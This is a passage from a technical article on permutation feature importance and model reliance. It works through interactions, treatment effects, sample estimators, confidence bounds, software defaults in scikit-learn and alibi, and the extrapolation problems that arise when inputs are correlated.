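The total stays at 2, but the first part, the one that matters for deciding which inputs to drop, shrinks to less than a tenth of it. Bénard and colleagues find no clear interpretation for the third part, and they consider shuffling misleading when inputs are dependent, although they regard it as quite suitable for ranking inputs if the conditional mean is additive. (Drawing X1′ from records with the same X2 restores the factor of 2 for correlated inputs.)

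### Interactions count in full for each input

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Let X1 and X2 be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X1X2 + ε, where the noise ε has variance 1. The conditional mean of Y is x1x2, which explains a variance of 1.

When we swap X1, the swapped-in value matches the original half the time, and the prediction stays the same. The other half of the time, the prediction changes sign, which moves it by 2 and makes the squared change 4. The difference is therefore 2, and model reliance is 3. The same is true for X2.

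Halving each difference to allow for the factor of 2 gives 1 for each input, so each appears to account for all the explained variance. Both figures are correct. The best prediction from X2 alone is always 0, so a model without X1 can explain none of the variance, and the same is true of a model without X2. But the figures are not shares of a total, since they add up to twice the explained variance. With a product of ten such inputs, each of the ten would appear to account for all of it.

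The single differences aren't enough to detect the interaction. If the outcome were the sum of the two inputs plus noise, each difference would again be 2 and each reliance 3. Swapping both inputs together distinguishes the two cases.

| Outcome | Explained variance | Difference for X1 | Difference for X2 | Difference for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 + X2 + ε | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| X1X2 + ε | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

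In the second row, scrambling one input destroys all the useful information, so scrambling the other as well doesn't increase the loss further. The comparison works only for independent inputs, because correlation also makes the increase in loss from scrambling both inputs differ from the sum of the increases from scrambling each alone.

Some importance measures do add up to the model's total predictive power. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide that total among the inputs by averaging what each input adds to every possible subset of the others. In the product example, each input would receive half the explained variance.

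The drawback is that the Shapley-based measure can assign importance to an input the model doesn't need. Reyero Lobo and colleagues simulated two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.6 and an outcome that depended only on the first. The measure gave the second input a clearly positive importance. Its definition implies a value of 18%, the average of the 36% of the outcome's variance that the second input explains on its own and the 0% it adds once the first is known. The difference form of model reliance gives the second input exactly 0, because the conditional mean doesn't involve it.

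### Treatment effects

Fisher and colleagues describe model reliance as an experiment on a model, in which we intervene on one of its inputs and observe how its accuracy changes. In one setting, the result also depends directly on how an intervention would affect people.

Let X1 be a treatment T that a patient either receives (1) or doesn't (0), and let X2 be the patient's characteristics before treatment, C. Each patient has two potential outcomes, Y1 with treatment and Y0 without, of which only one ever happens. The effect for that patient is Y1 − Y0. The average effect among patients with the same characteristics is the conditional average treatment effect, CATE(C). For the conditional mean function under squared error, and on two assumptions explained below, Fisher and colleagues show that

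MR = 1 + Var(T) / E[Var(Y | T, C)] × (S0 + S1)

S1 is the variance of CATE(C) among treated patients plus the square of their average treatment effect, and S0 is the same quantity for untreated patients.

The form of the result follows from the squared change in the prediction. A swap changes the prediction only if a treated patient receives an untreated patient's value of T, or the reverse. If p is the share of patients treated, each of these happens with probability p(1 − p), which is also the variance of T. The prediction then changes by CATE(C), and the average square of that change is the squared mean of CATE(C) plus its variance. The denominator, E[Var(Y | T, C)], is the original loss.

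Consider a randomised trial that treats half the patients, with an effect of 2 for everyone and a residual variance of 1. The variance of treatment, Var(T), is 1/4. S0 and S1 are the squared mean effect plus the variance of the effect, among untreated and treated patients respectively, and both equal 2² + 0 = 4. Model reliance is therefore MR = 1 + (1/4) × (4 + 4) = 3, which means that swapping in independent draws of treatment triples the model's expected loss.

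This figure depends on Var(T) as well as on the effect of 2. If the trial treated a tenth of the patients, Var(T) would be 0.09 and model reliance would fall to 1.72, although the treatment would work just as well. An effect of −2 would give the same results as an effect of 2, so model reliance doesn't distinguish a beneficial treatment from a harmful one.

Model reliance can also be high when the average treatment effect is zero. Suppose the treatment raises the outcome by 2 for half the patients and lowers it by 2 for the rest, and C records which group each patient belongs to. The average effect is zero, but the variance of CATE(C) is 4, so with half the patients treated, model reliance is again 3. If C doesn't record the group, treated and untreated patients have the same expected outcome and model reliance is 1, even though the treatment changes every patient's outcome.

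The causal reading depends on both positivity and conditional ignorability, which randomisation secures. Positivity requires that every kind of patient has some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. Otherwise, the data would contain no comparison for some patients. Conditional ignorability requires that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes.

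Ignorability is the harder assumption to defend outside a trial. Suppose a drug does nothing, but doctors give it to exactly the half of patients whose disease is mild, and severity isn't recorded. If patients with mild disease score 2 points higher than the others, and the residual variance is 1, the conditional mean is 2 points higher for treated patients than for untreated ones. Model reliance is then 3, the same as in the trial of the drug that worked.

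## Estimating reliance from a sample, and how far off the estimate can be

The original loss and the switched loss are population averages, so the lender has to estimate both from a file of n past applicants whose outcomes it knows. It can estimate the original loss by averaging the formula's losses on the n records. To estimate the switched loss, it needs records in which one applicant's income is replaced with another's, and it can make these from the same file in several ways. We assume for now that the lender fixed the formula before it collected the file.

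### Three ways to pair the records

The main estimator in Fisher and colleagues' paper uses every possible pair.

1. Take one record and keep its outcome and its X2.
2. Give it the X1 of each of the other n − 1 records in turn, and compute the loss each time.
3. Do the same for every record.
4. Average the n(n − 1) losses.

For 1,000 records this takes 999,000 predictions per input, and for 100,000 records about 10 billion. It takes far fewer if X1 has few distinct values. With a yes-or-no input, the analyst needs only two predictions per record, one for each value, and weights the two losses by how often each value occurs among the other records.

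For large files, Fisher and colleagues propose a split-half estimator.

1. Divide the records into two halves, leaving one out if n is odd.
2. Match each record in the first half with one in the second.
3. Swap X1 within each matched pair.
4. Average the losses of all the altered records.

This takes only n predictions. The third method is the shuffle, applied to the whole model.

1. Put the X1 column in random order and leave the other columns alone.
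2. Average the n losses.
3. Repeat with a new random order until there are K averages, and take their mean.

This takes Kn predictions. However the switched loss is estimated, the analyst then divides it by the estimated original loss to get model reliance, or subtracts the original loss from it to get the difference form.

### Three records by hand

This example uses three records (x1, x2, y): (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 3). The model is f = x1 + x2 and the loss is squared error. Each row of the table keeps one record's x2 and y, and each column supplies one record's x1.

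| | x1 = 0, from record 1 | x1 = 1, from record 2 | x1 = 3, from record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record 1: x2 = 1, y = 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Record 2: x2 = 2, y = 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Record 3: x2 = 1, y = 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right contains the losses on the original records, which are 1, 0 and 1. Their average, 2/3, is the estimated original loss. The other six cells add up to 14, so the all-pairs switched loss is 14/6, or 7/3. The estimated model reliance is 7/3 divided by 2/3, which is 3.5, and the difference between the two losses is 5/3.

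A shuffle picks three cells, one from each row and each column. Only two shuffles pick no diagonal cells. One picks 0, 4 and 4, for an average of 8/3 and a reliance of 4. The other picks 4, 1 and 1, for an average of 2 and a reliance of 3. The all-pairs estimate is halfway between these two reliances.

With three records, the split-half method has to leave one out. Leaving out record 3 gives a switched loss of 0.5 (the average of 1 and 0), leaving out record 2 gives 4 (the average of 4 and 4), and leaving out record 1 gives 2.5 (the average of 4 and 1). The mean of these three losses is again 7/3, but any one of them could be far off.

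### A shortcut for linear models

For a linear model under squared error, the all-pairs estimate doesn't require n(n − 1) predictions. Write r for what is left of a record's outcome after subtracting the other inputs' contribution, y − β2x2, and g for the contribution of the input of interest, β1x1. The loss when record j receives record i's value is

(rⱼ − gᵢ)² = rⱼ² + gᵢ² − 2rⱼgᵢ

The squares involve one record each. The products involve two, but the sum of rⱼgᵢ over all i and j is just the sum of the r's times the sum of the g's, and subtracting the n products in which i and j are the same record leaves the pairs we want. With Σ for a sum over the n records,

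ê_switch = (Σr² + Σg²)/n − 2(Σr × Σg − Σrg) / (n(n − 1))

where the hat marks an estimate. One pass through the data gives all five sums, so the cost grows in proportion to n. In the example, r is 1, 1 and 2, and g is 0, 1 and 3. The formula gives 16/3 − 3 = 7/3, as before.

Fisher and colleagues write the shortcut in matrix form, which also covers groups of inputs, and extend it to additive models. Subtracting the original loss from the all-pairs loss gives exactly twice the sample covariance of r and g, with the usual divisor of n − 1. This is the sample version of the covariance formula for any linear model.

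### Values that stay in place

A random shuffle usually leaves some values where they were. Seldon's *PermutationImportance*, the documentation for a method in the Python library alibi, gives an example with four records where the shuffle swaps only the last two. The first two records keep their own values, so their losses stay low and lower the estimate of the switched loss.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. If all orders are equally likely, a record receives each of the n values with probability 1/n, and one of them is its own. Its expected loss after the shuffle is therefore the average of its whole row in the table, including the diagonal cell. Averaging over the rows gives the average of all n² cells. Of these, n lie on the diagonal and have the average ê_orig, while the other n(n − 1) have the average ê_switch:

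expected shuffled loss = (1/n) ê_orig + ((n − 1)/n) ê_switch

Subtracting ê_orig from both sides gives

expected rise in loss = ((n − 1)/n) × (ê_switch − ê_orig)

For the three records, this is 2/3 of 5/3, or 10/9. We can check it by listing all six shuffles. The rise in loss is 0 if nothing moves. It is 0, 2 and 4/3 for the three shuffles that leave one value in place, and 2 and 4/3 for the two that move everything. The average over all six is 10/9.

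On average, exactly one record keeps its own value, however large the file is. The shortfall is therefore a third with three records, 1% with 100 and 0.1% with 1,000. Multiplying the rise in loss by n/(n − 1) removes it. Another remedy is to use only shuffles that move every value. *Asymptotic Unbiasedness of the Permutation Importance Measure in Random Forest Models* (2019) adopts this restriction, under which a shuffled value has the same effect on average as an independent copy. A simple way to do it is to slide the column down by a random number of places, from 1 to n − 1, and move the values that fall off the end to the top. (A borrowed income may happen to equal the applicant's own. That does no harm if it comes from a different applicant, because two independent draws can also coincide.)

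The scikit-learn reference page *sklearn.inspection.permutation importance* gives an example small enough to show the shortfall. It has six records, three with x1 = 1 and y = 1 and three with x1 = 0 and y = 0, and a classifier that gets them all right. For each record, three of the other five have the opposite value of x1, so the all-pairs difference is 0.6. A random shuffle should give 5/6 of that, or 0.5, and the reported average over ten shuffles is 0.4666.

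If these records came from a population in which half the outcomes are 1, the true difference would be 0.5, so the shuffled estimate is correct here and the all-pairs estimate is too high. Half the outcomes in this sample are 1, which makes the all-pairs estimate as large as it can be with six records. Over many samples of six, the all-pairs estimates would average 0.5 and the shuffled estimates 0.417.

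### U-statistics

The all-pairs estimate is a U-statistic, a kind of average that Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948. A U-statistic averages a function of m records over every choice of m different records in the sample. For example, the sample variance has m = 2, because it averages half the squared difference between two values over all pairs. The estimated original loss has m = 1 and the all-pairs switched loss has m = 2. The split-half estimate is also a U-statistic if each matched pair counts as one observation. Fisher and colleagues believe they were the first to connect permutation importance with the theory of U-statistics.

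U-statistics are unbiased, which means that their average over many samples equals the population quantity. This holds for the switched loss because each off-diagonal cell combines two different records, drawn independently from the population. Each cell's expected value is therefore e_switch, and so is the expected value of their average.

The ratio of two unbiased estimates is not itself unbiased, although Seldon suggests otherwise for model reliance. In the linear example, the outcome is X1 + X2 + ε and the true reliance is 3. If the noise is normal, the estimated reliance from n records averages 1 + 2n/(n − 2), which is 3.4 for 12 records and 3.02 for 202. The average is too high because the original loss in a small sample is sometimes very low by chance, and dividing by it gives a very high ratio.

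U-statistics are also approximately normal in large samples, so an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the true value about 95% of the time. The standard error of the difference must account for each record appearing in both a row and a column of the table. Each record's score is the average of the other cells in its row (its losses with other records' input values), plus the average of the other cells in its column (other records' losses with its input value), minus its diagonal cell. The standard error is the standard deviation of these n scores divided by √n. The three records have scores of 3.5, 3 and 5.5, which gives a standard error of 0.76. Three records are far too few for a normal approximation, so this example only illustrates the arithmetic, which is the same for larger samples.

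### How wide the intervals are

A normal approximation may be poor in a given sample. Hoeffding's inequalities avoid it, and they hold for every sample size and every population, as long as the loss has known limits. With 0-1 loss the limits are 0 and 1. For a sample of n records (n even), the inequalities are

P(|ê_orig − e_orig| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

P(|ê_switch − e_switch| > t) ≤ 2 exp(−nt²)

The second bound is weaker because n records contain only n/2 pairs that have no record in common. Allowing each estimate a 2.5% chance of missing gives 95% confidence in both at once. With n = 1,000, setting the right-hand sides to 0.025 gives t = 0.047 for the original loss and t = 0.066 for the switched loss. The difference is then within 0.047 + 0.066, or about 0.11, of its target. The split-half estimate has the same guarantee, even though it uses far fewer pairs.

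For the lender's income-only rule, the true error rates are 25% before the swap and 50% after it. Suppose a sample of 1,000 applicants happens to give exactly these figures.

| 95% interval from | Difference | Model reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequalities | 0.14 to 0.36 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Normal approximation | 0.22 to 0.28 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

For the difference, Hoeffding's intervals are more than four times as wide as the normal ones, because they must cover the worst possible population. I would report the normal interval unless the sample is small or a few records have very large losses, and use the Hoeffding interval as a check that needs almost no assumptions. Both widths are proportional to 1/√n, so halving them takes four times as many applicants.

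Both also assume that the records are independent. If the file contains several applications from the same people, the lender has less information than n independent records would provide, and the true uncertainty is greater. Each interval also covers only one input. An analyst who computes 95% intervals for 20 inputs should expect about one of them to miss the true value, so Burk and colleagues recommend correcting for multiple tests.

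An estimated reliance slightly below 1 is also not unusual. If a model uses an input that doesn't improve its accuracy, as with the phone digits, the true difference is 0 and about half of all samples will give a negative estimate.

### What more shuffles can and cannot fix

Repeating the shuffle reduces the error from the random order but not the error from the sample. With infinitely many shuffles, the average result would equal (n − 1)/n times the all-pairs difference for this sample.

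For the lender's rule and 1,000 applicants, the standard errors are as follows, in percentage points. The true difference is 25.

| Number of shuffles | Error from shuffling | Error from the sample | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.28 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 1.28 | 1.45 |
| 50 | 0.21 | 1.28 | 1.30 |

Going from one shuffle to five removes about a quarter of the combined error. Going from five to 50 removes another tenth, and further shuffles remove almost none. The all-pairs estimate has no shuffling error but has the same sampling error of 1.28.

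Reading the spread between shuffles as a margin of error understates the uncertainty. With 50 shuffles, that spread alone gives a margin of plus or minus 0.4 points, while the correct margin is about 2.5.

Readers could easily make this mistake with an example in *Permutation feature importance*, a page of scikit-learn's user guide. The example shuffles each input to a linear model of diabetes data 30 times in a validation set. The top input, s5, has an importance of 0.204 ± 0.050, measured as the fall in R², where 0.050 is the standard deviation between single shuffles. The average of the 30 shuffles is more precise, with a shuffling error of about 0.009, but neither number includes the error from having these patients in the validation set rather than others. The example lists only inputs whose importance exceeds twice the standard deviation, which is a reasonable way to shorten a list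 but not a significance test.

The same two sources of error appear in random forests, where each tree has its own shuffle, so adding trees has the same effect as adding repeats. Föge, Schmid and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Central Limit Theorem for the Permutation Importance Measure* that the forest measure is approximately normal, with a variance made up of one term that shrinks as the sample grows and another that shrinks as the number of trees grows. Earlier work had assumed normality based on simulations. The 2024 proof requires independent inputs, an additive conditional mean and shuffles that move every value. It applies to the input's importance in the population, not the reliance of one fitted forest.

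### Training data or held-out data

So far we have assumed that the model was fixed before the analyst saw the records. If the analyst reuses the training data, the model depends on these records, so the cells of the table no longer have the right expected values.

An extreme case shows what happens to the two losses. Suppose an analyst fits a linear model to 50 records, each with 40 independent, normally distributed inputs. The outcome is pure noise with variance 1, so none of the inputs helps predict it. The analyst uses least squares, which chooses the weights with the lowest average squared error on these 50 records. The table gives averages over many such data sets.

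| | Original loss | Loss after swapping one input | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 training records | 0.18 | 0.42 | 2.3 |
| New records | 6.1 | 6.1 | 1 |

On the training records, the original loss is far too low because the weights fit the noise. Swapping an input spoils part of that fit, so the loss more than doubles and a useless input looks important. The switched loss is also too low, since the other 39 inputs still fit the noise. On new records, the weights don't fit the noise, so the ratio is 1, as with the phone digits. A model that fits its training data perfectly, such as a fully grown tree, has an original loss of 0 on that data, so its reliance on the training data is undefined.

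Using held-out records avoids all this but leaves fewer records for training. Comparing estimates from the training and held-out sets can still be useful because, according to the scikit-learn documentation, inputs that matter on the training set but not on the held-out set may be the ones causing the overfitting.

Fisher and colleagues show that holding out data is not always necessary. Their Theorem 5 is a uniform bound, meaning that it limits the error of estimated reliance for every model in a class at the same time. It therefore applies to whichever model in the class training produces, even if the same records are used for training and for estimating reliance.

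The bound on the estimate's error depends on how flexible the model class is, as measured by a covering number. This is the smallest number of models such that every model in the class has a loss within r of one of them on any population. The bound contains the logarithm of the covering number, plus a few multiples of r.

For example, suppose the lender considers all scoring rules that give each of ten yes-or-no inputs a whole-number weight from −5 to 5 and predict repayment when the total is above a fixed value. There are 11¹⁰ such rules, about 26 billion. With 1,000 applicants and 0-1 loss, the bound for the difference form guarantees an error of at most 0.29 for all of them, compared with 0.11 for one rule fixed in advance. A bound of 0.29 is too wide to be of much use when the difference itself is 0.25. Getting back to 0.11 would take about 6,500 applicants, a modest increase for so many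 rules.

The theorem also requires a limit on the loss of every model in the class. It doesn't apply to the least-squares example, where the weights, and therefore the loss, can be arbitrarily large. Fisher and colleagues describe intervals from related bounds as impractically wide and use them mainly to justify their point estimates. In their analysis of criminal records, they trained a reference model on 500 records and used 2,873 others to estimate its reliance. I think using separate data for training and estimation is the right default. The theorem's guarantee is strongest for simple models and large samples, where overfitting is a minor problem anyway.

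### One forest or many trees

Random forests have held-out data built in, since each tree can be scored on its out-of-bag records. But the average of the trees' scores is a different quantity from the score of the whole forest when the input is shuffled, even with the same records and the same shuffle.

For a forest that averages its trees' predictions, the trees' average squared error on any record equals the forest's squared error plus the variance of the trees' predictions. The trees' average importance therefore equals the forest's importance plus the increase in this variance when the input is scrambled.

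The increase can be large if different trees use different inputs for the same purpose. Two simple models, 2x1 and 2x2, can stand in for the trees in the earlier example, where the outcome is X1 + X2 + ε and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9. Their average is x1 + x2, the best possible predictor. Swapping X1 raises the loss of the first model by 7.6 and leaves the second unchanged, so the average rise is 3.8. The combined model's loss rises by only 2. The remaining 1.8 is the increase in disagreement between the two models, whose predictions nearly match on real records, where x1 and x2 are close, but not on swapped ones.

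A lender that decides on applications with the combined prediction needs the figure for that prediction. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* also favours working with the combined model. But out-of-bag records are new only to a particular tree, and in a forest of 500 trees practically every record was used to train some of them. The analyst must therefore either use a separate test set or pool only the out-of-bag predictions, as Breiman did.

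### What the software computes

Three current packages accept any fitted model, but they use different estimators and different defaults.

| Package and mode | Replacement values | Default result | Repeats | Spread it reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alibi, exact | all n(n − 1) pairs | ratio | none needed | none |
| alibi, estimate | swap between random halves | ratio | 50 by default | between repeats |
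| scikit-learn | random shuffles | fall in score | 5 by default | between repeats |
| xplainfi, one fitted model | random shuffles | loss of performance | set by the analyst | scores for each repeat |

alibi follows Fisher and colleagues most closely. According to Seldon's *Source code for alibi.explainers.permutation_importance*, the default is the estimate mode, which puts the records in a new random order before each split and leaves one out if their number is odd. Seldon describes the standard deviation over repeats as error bars and suggests that several splits can provide confidence intervals. Every split uses the same n records, however, so these bars cover only the error from random pairing.

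The two modes can disagree for some metrics, however many repeats the analyst runs. The exact mode pools all the predictions and computes the metric once, while the estimate mode computes it in every repeat and averages the results. Apart from chance, these give the same result when the metric is itself an average over records, such as mean squared error, but not for other metrics. In the three-record example, the root mean squared error is √(7/3), or 1.53, when computed from the pooled predictions, but 1.43 when averaged over the three possible splits.

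alibi also accepts scores, where higher is better, and then divides the original score by the scrambled one. For the lender's rule, accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, so the ratio is 1.5. The ratio of error rates for the same rule and the same swap is 2. Only the second is model reliance.

scikit-learn reports the fall in whatever score the analyst chooses. If the score is R², the result converts easily:

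MR = 1 + importance / (1 − R²)

In the diabetes example R² is 0.356, so the importance of 0.204 for s5 corresponds to a reliance of about 1.32.

scikit-learn's *_permutation_importance.py*, the source code from version 1.7.2, uses plain random shuffles, so its results have the (n − 1)/n shortfall. It also has a trap for people with large files. An option called max_samples limits the calculation to a random subset of the records. The description of the option mentions a draw in each repeat, but the code draws one subset and uses it for every repeat, while it computes the original score on all the records. If the model happens to do better or worse on that subset, every input's importance shifts by the same amount. Even an input that the model ignores can then get a nonzero importance, with a reported standard deviation of 0. Drawing the subset first and passing only those records to the function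 avoids the problem. (scikit-learn (2026) released version 1.9.0 in June, so users of newer versions should check whether this still applies.)

xplainfi, an R package, can analyse either one fitted model or a training method. If the analyst supplies a trained model, it requires exactly one test set and measures that model's importance scores. If the analyst supplies an untrained one, it trains a new model on each of several splits and averages their scores, which is no longer the reliance of any single model. Its corrected confidence intervals for shuffled importance apply only to this second use.

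Burk and colleagues mention another package, fippy for Python, that offers simple intervals for a fitted model based on the losses of individual test records. Analysts who build such an interval themselves can get the wrong width if they use the obvious method, which treats the n records' rises in loss, each averaged over many shuffles, as independent observations. This method accounts for how a record's loss changes when it receives other records' values, but ignores how its own value changes their losses. For the lender's income rule, the resulting interval is about 7% too wide. For the linear example with a reliance of 3 and normal noise, it is 29% too narrow, because records with extreme values of X1 also cause large losses when other records receive those values.

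## When inputs are correlated and swapping creates records that cannot occur

A health insurer might use inputs such as sex and pregnancy status to predict how often people will see a doctor. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. Shuffling employment status would produce retired children. The model still returns predictions for these records, and their losses count towards the switched loss, although nothing in the training data constrained those predictions.

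Swapping breaks the link between X1 and X2, so it draws them from the product p(x1) × p(x2). Unless the inputs are independent, some swapped records combine values that rarely or never occur together in real ones, and the model has to extrapolate.

Suppose half the insurer's customers are women, a tenth of the women are pregnant, and pregnant women average 10 visits a year while everybody else averages 2. Tree A splits only on pregnancy. Tree B splits on sex first, predicts 2 visits for every man, and splits on pregnancy only for women. The two trees make the same prediction for every customer who can exist, so they are equally accurate on any real data. But swapping pregnancy status raises the squared-error loss of tree A by 6.08 and that of tree B by 4.48, because tree A predicts 10 visits for a pregnant man and tree B predicts 2.

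Even if we knew the conditional mean function, we couldn't tell which figure is right. Both trees equal that function wherever it is defined, and it is undefined for pregnant men because there are none whose number of visits could be averaged.

More often, the swapped records are possible but unusual. In the earlier linear example, where the outcome is X1 + X2 + ε and the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, the two inputs are within 1.15 of each other in 99% of real records. After a swap, 42% of records have a wider gap, and these account for 84% of the rise in loss. The model in that example is the true function, so its predictions for those records are right, but a fitted model would have had almost no such records to learn from.

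### The Hooker and Mentch simulation

Hooker and Mentch tested how much this matters on simulated data for which they knew the right answer. Their revised version, Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019; journal version 2021), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, keeps the simulation. It has ten inputs, x1 to x10, each uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0x6 + 0.5x7 + 0.8x8 + 1.2x9 + 1.5x10 + ε

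where the noise ε has a standard deviation of 0.1. In one version all ten inputs are independent. In the other, x1 and x2 have a Gaussian copula with correlation 0.9, which means drawing two normal values with that correlation and converting each to its percentile. Each input is still uniform, but the two are rarely far apart.

The true function is additive, so the difference form for each input is twice the variance of its term, however the inputs are correlated. For a model that has learned the function, the inputs should therefore rank as follows, from least to most important.

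| Input | Coefficient | Difference for the true function | Correct rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| x6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 2 |
| x8 | 0.8 | 0.11 | 3 |
| x1 to x5 | 1 | 0.17 | tied for 4 to 8 |
| x9 | 1.2 | 0.24 | 9 |
| x10 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 10 |

Hooker and Mentch fitted a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with 20 hidden units to data sets of 2,000 records. They shuffled each input in the training data, ranked the inputs by the resulting importance and averaged the ranks over repeated data sets. The number of repetitions is 50 in the text of both versions of the paper but 10 in the caption to the results. For the forests, they also computed the usual out-of-bag importance.

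When the inputs were independent, all three kinds of model ranked them correctly, including the ties. When the correlation was 0.9, the linear models still did, but the forests and neural networks ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same coefficient. They also often ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger one. Shuffling training data can inflate importance through overfitting, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same procedure gave the right order when the inputs were independent.

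A follow-up varied the correlation from 0 to 0.9 and the sample size from 100 to 5,000, with the coefficients of x1 and x2 lowered to 0.8. In small samples, any correlation made these two inputs look more important than x3, x4 and x5. Larger samples removed this error when the correlation was weak. When the correlation was strong, larger samples reduced the error, but the average rank of x1 and x2 never fell below 5. Both versions of the paper give the correct rank as 5 in the text and 4 in a caption. The coefficients imply 4, because three inputs now share places 3 to 5, which average 4. Some of the error therefore remained under strong correlation, even with 5,000 records.

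### Why the forest goes wrong and the linear model doesn't

A linear model applies the same weight to an input in every record. With 2,000 records and a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the weight on x1 is only about 0.017, so ordinary records are enough to estimate the weight precisely. The model's predictions for unusual records are right because the simulated outcome is linear everywhere, which an analyst could not assume of real data.

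In a smaller example, Hooker and Mentch grew a forest on 200 records and repeated this 100 times. The outcome is x1 plus a little noise (standard deviation 0.05), x2 has no effect, and the two inputs again have a correlation of 0.9. The training records lie along the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) and leave two corners of the square nearly empty, while the shuffled records fill the whole square.

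A regression tree divides the square into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in the same box as the new record. Take a record at (0.1, 0.1) whose x2 becomes 0.9 after a swap. There are no training records near (0.1, 0.9), so the box containing that point must extend to the diagonal to include any. If the tree made its nearby splits on x1, the box is tall and narrow and reaches down to records with x1 near 0.1, so the tree correctly predicts about 0.1. If the splits were on x2, the box is wide and flat and reaches across to records near (0.9, 0.9), so the tree predicts about 0.9.

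Trees split on x2 because it is a good stand-in for x1 and a forest chooses each split from a random selection of the inputs. If half the trees split on x1 and half on x2, the forest predicts 0.5 where the right answer is 0.1. The squared error is 0.16, or 64 times the noise variance, so x2 looks important although the outcome doesn't depend on it.

In the ten-input simulation, x1 and x2 both have real effects, and the trees' errors partly cancel when averaged. At (0.1, 0.9) the two inputs should contribute 1.0 in total. A tree that split on x1 uses records where they contribute about 0.2, and a tree that split on x2 uses records where they contribute about 1.8. Averaging the two trees gives the right total, but each tree is off by about 0.8. This may be why the inflation in small samples was worst for the out-of-bag measure, which scores the trees one at a time.

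The whole forest also gives too much importance to both inputs, which cancelling errors don't explain. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to the stronger joint signal. When x1 and x2 rise and fall together, their sum has 1.9 times the variance it would have if they were independent, so the trees split on them more often. With more splits, the forest fits their effect more closely, whereas it tends to flatten the effects of other inputs near the ends of their range.

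Hooker and Mentch found a different failure in neural networks. When they trained 100 networks on the two-input example, predictions varied much more from one network to another away from the diagonal than near it. These erratic predictions also raise the loss after a swap.

Hooker and Mentch also use real data, training a forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 inputs. Temperature ranked high on out-of-bag importance but quite low when they shuffled it and then trained a new forest. This is weaker evidence of extrapolation than the simulation, because a new forest can use the month and the season in place of temperature. The two rankings could therefore differ even if the original forest extrapolated perfectly.

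### Whether correlation raises or lowers the score

Correlation between inputs raises their importance in some studies, lowers it in others and does not change it in the rest. These results are compatible because the studies hold different things fixed.

| Held fixed as the correlation rises | Model | Difference form |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients of the true linear function | The true function, or a linear model close to it | Stays the same |
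| Coefficients of the true linear function | A fitted forest or neural network | Can rise, through extrapolation |
| Each input's correlation with the outcome | The conditional mean function | Falls |

The last row is the case of two equally informative inputs from Gregorutti and colleagues. Each input's correlation with the outcome is held fixed, but it includes more of the other input's effect as the inputs become more correlated, so the best model's weights shrink. If each input has a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome, the difference falls from 0.98 to 0.27 as the correlation between the inputs rises from 0 to 0.9.

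The fall is steeper in larger groups. When every pair of inputs has a correlation of 0.5, the difference is 0.44 for each of two inputs but 0.03 for each of ten. Negative correlation raises the difference, because the inputs partly cancel and the best model has larger weights on both. For two inputs that each have a correlation of 0.4 with the outcome, the difference rises from 0.32 to 1.28 when the correlation between them goes from 0 to −0.5.

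Gregorutti and colleagues checked the formulas for positive correlations using forests of 1,000 trees. The average scores over 100 simulated data sets followed the predicted curves. All the inputs were equally important, so the check could not have revealed a ranking error like the one Hooker and Mentch found.

This fall in scores can mislead anyone who uses them to discard inputs. In another of their examples, two inputs have a covariance of 0.7 with the outcome and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, and four independent inputs have a covariance of 0.6 with the outcome. By the formula, each of the pair scores 0.27 and each of the four scores 0.72, so the most informative inputs are the first candidates for removal. If the analyst removes one of the pair and retrains the model, the other scores 0.98, the highest of the remaining inputs. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend retraining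 and recomputing the scores after every removal. In a simulation with 200 inputs, six of them informative, this procedure reached an average error of 0.042 with two inputs, compared with 0.23 when they kept the initial ranking.

### True to the model or true to the data

Critics of unrestricted swapping object that the score depends on predictions that the training data did not constrain. The two insurance trees are an extreme case, since their scores differ only because of customers who cannot exist. Borgonovo and colleagues regard the resulting errors as a flaw in every method that shuffles inputs without restriction. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods for explaining single predictions, Aas, Jullum and Løland raised a similar objection in risk management, where highly correlated inputs can get implausibly large scores.

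The best-known defence is *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019). It discusses Shapley values for single predictions, where an analyst also has to choose replacement values for inputs. The paper distinguishes an applicant's true income from the number entered into the formula. The two are normally equal, but only the number causes the formula's output. To learn what effect the number has, an experimenter would change it and leave the other numbers alone. The replacement should therefore be chosen without regard to the other inputs, even if income and debt are closely related in reality.

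Their main example is the model f(x1, x2) = x1, where x1 and x2 are coins that always land the same way. When both are 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5. If replacement values preserve the link between the coins, the Shapley method splits the 0.5 difference equally between the inputs, so x2 gets 0.25 although the model never uses it. With independent replacement values, x2 gets 0.

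Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, in which independent replacement came closer to the correct contributions. But they defined an input's correct contribution as its weight times its distance from its mean, which is exactly what independent replacement gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show how large the disagreement is but can't show which side is right.

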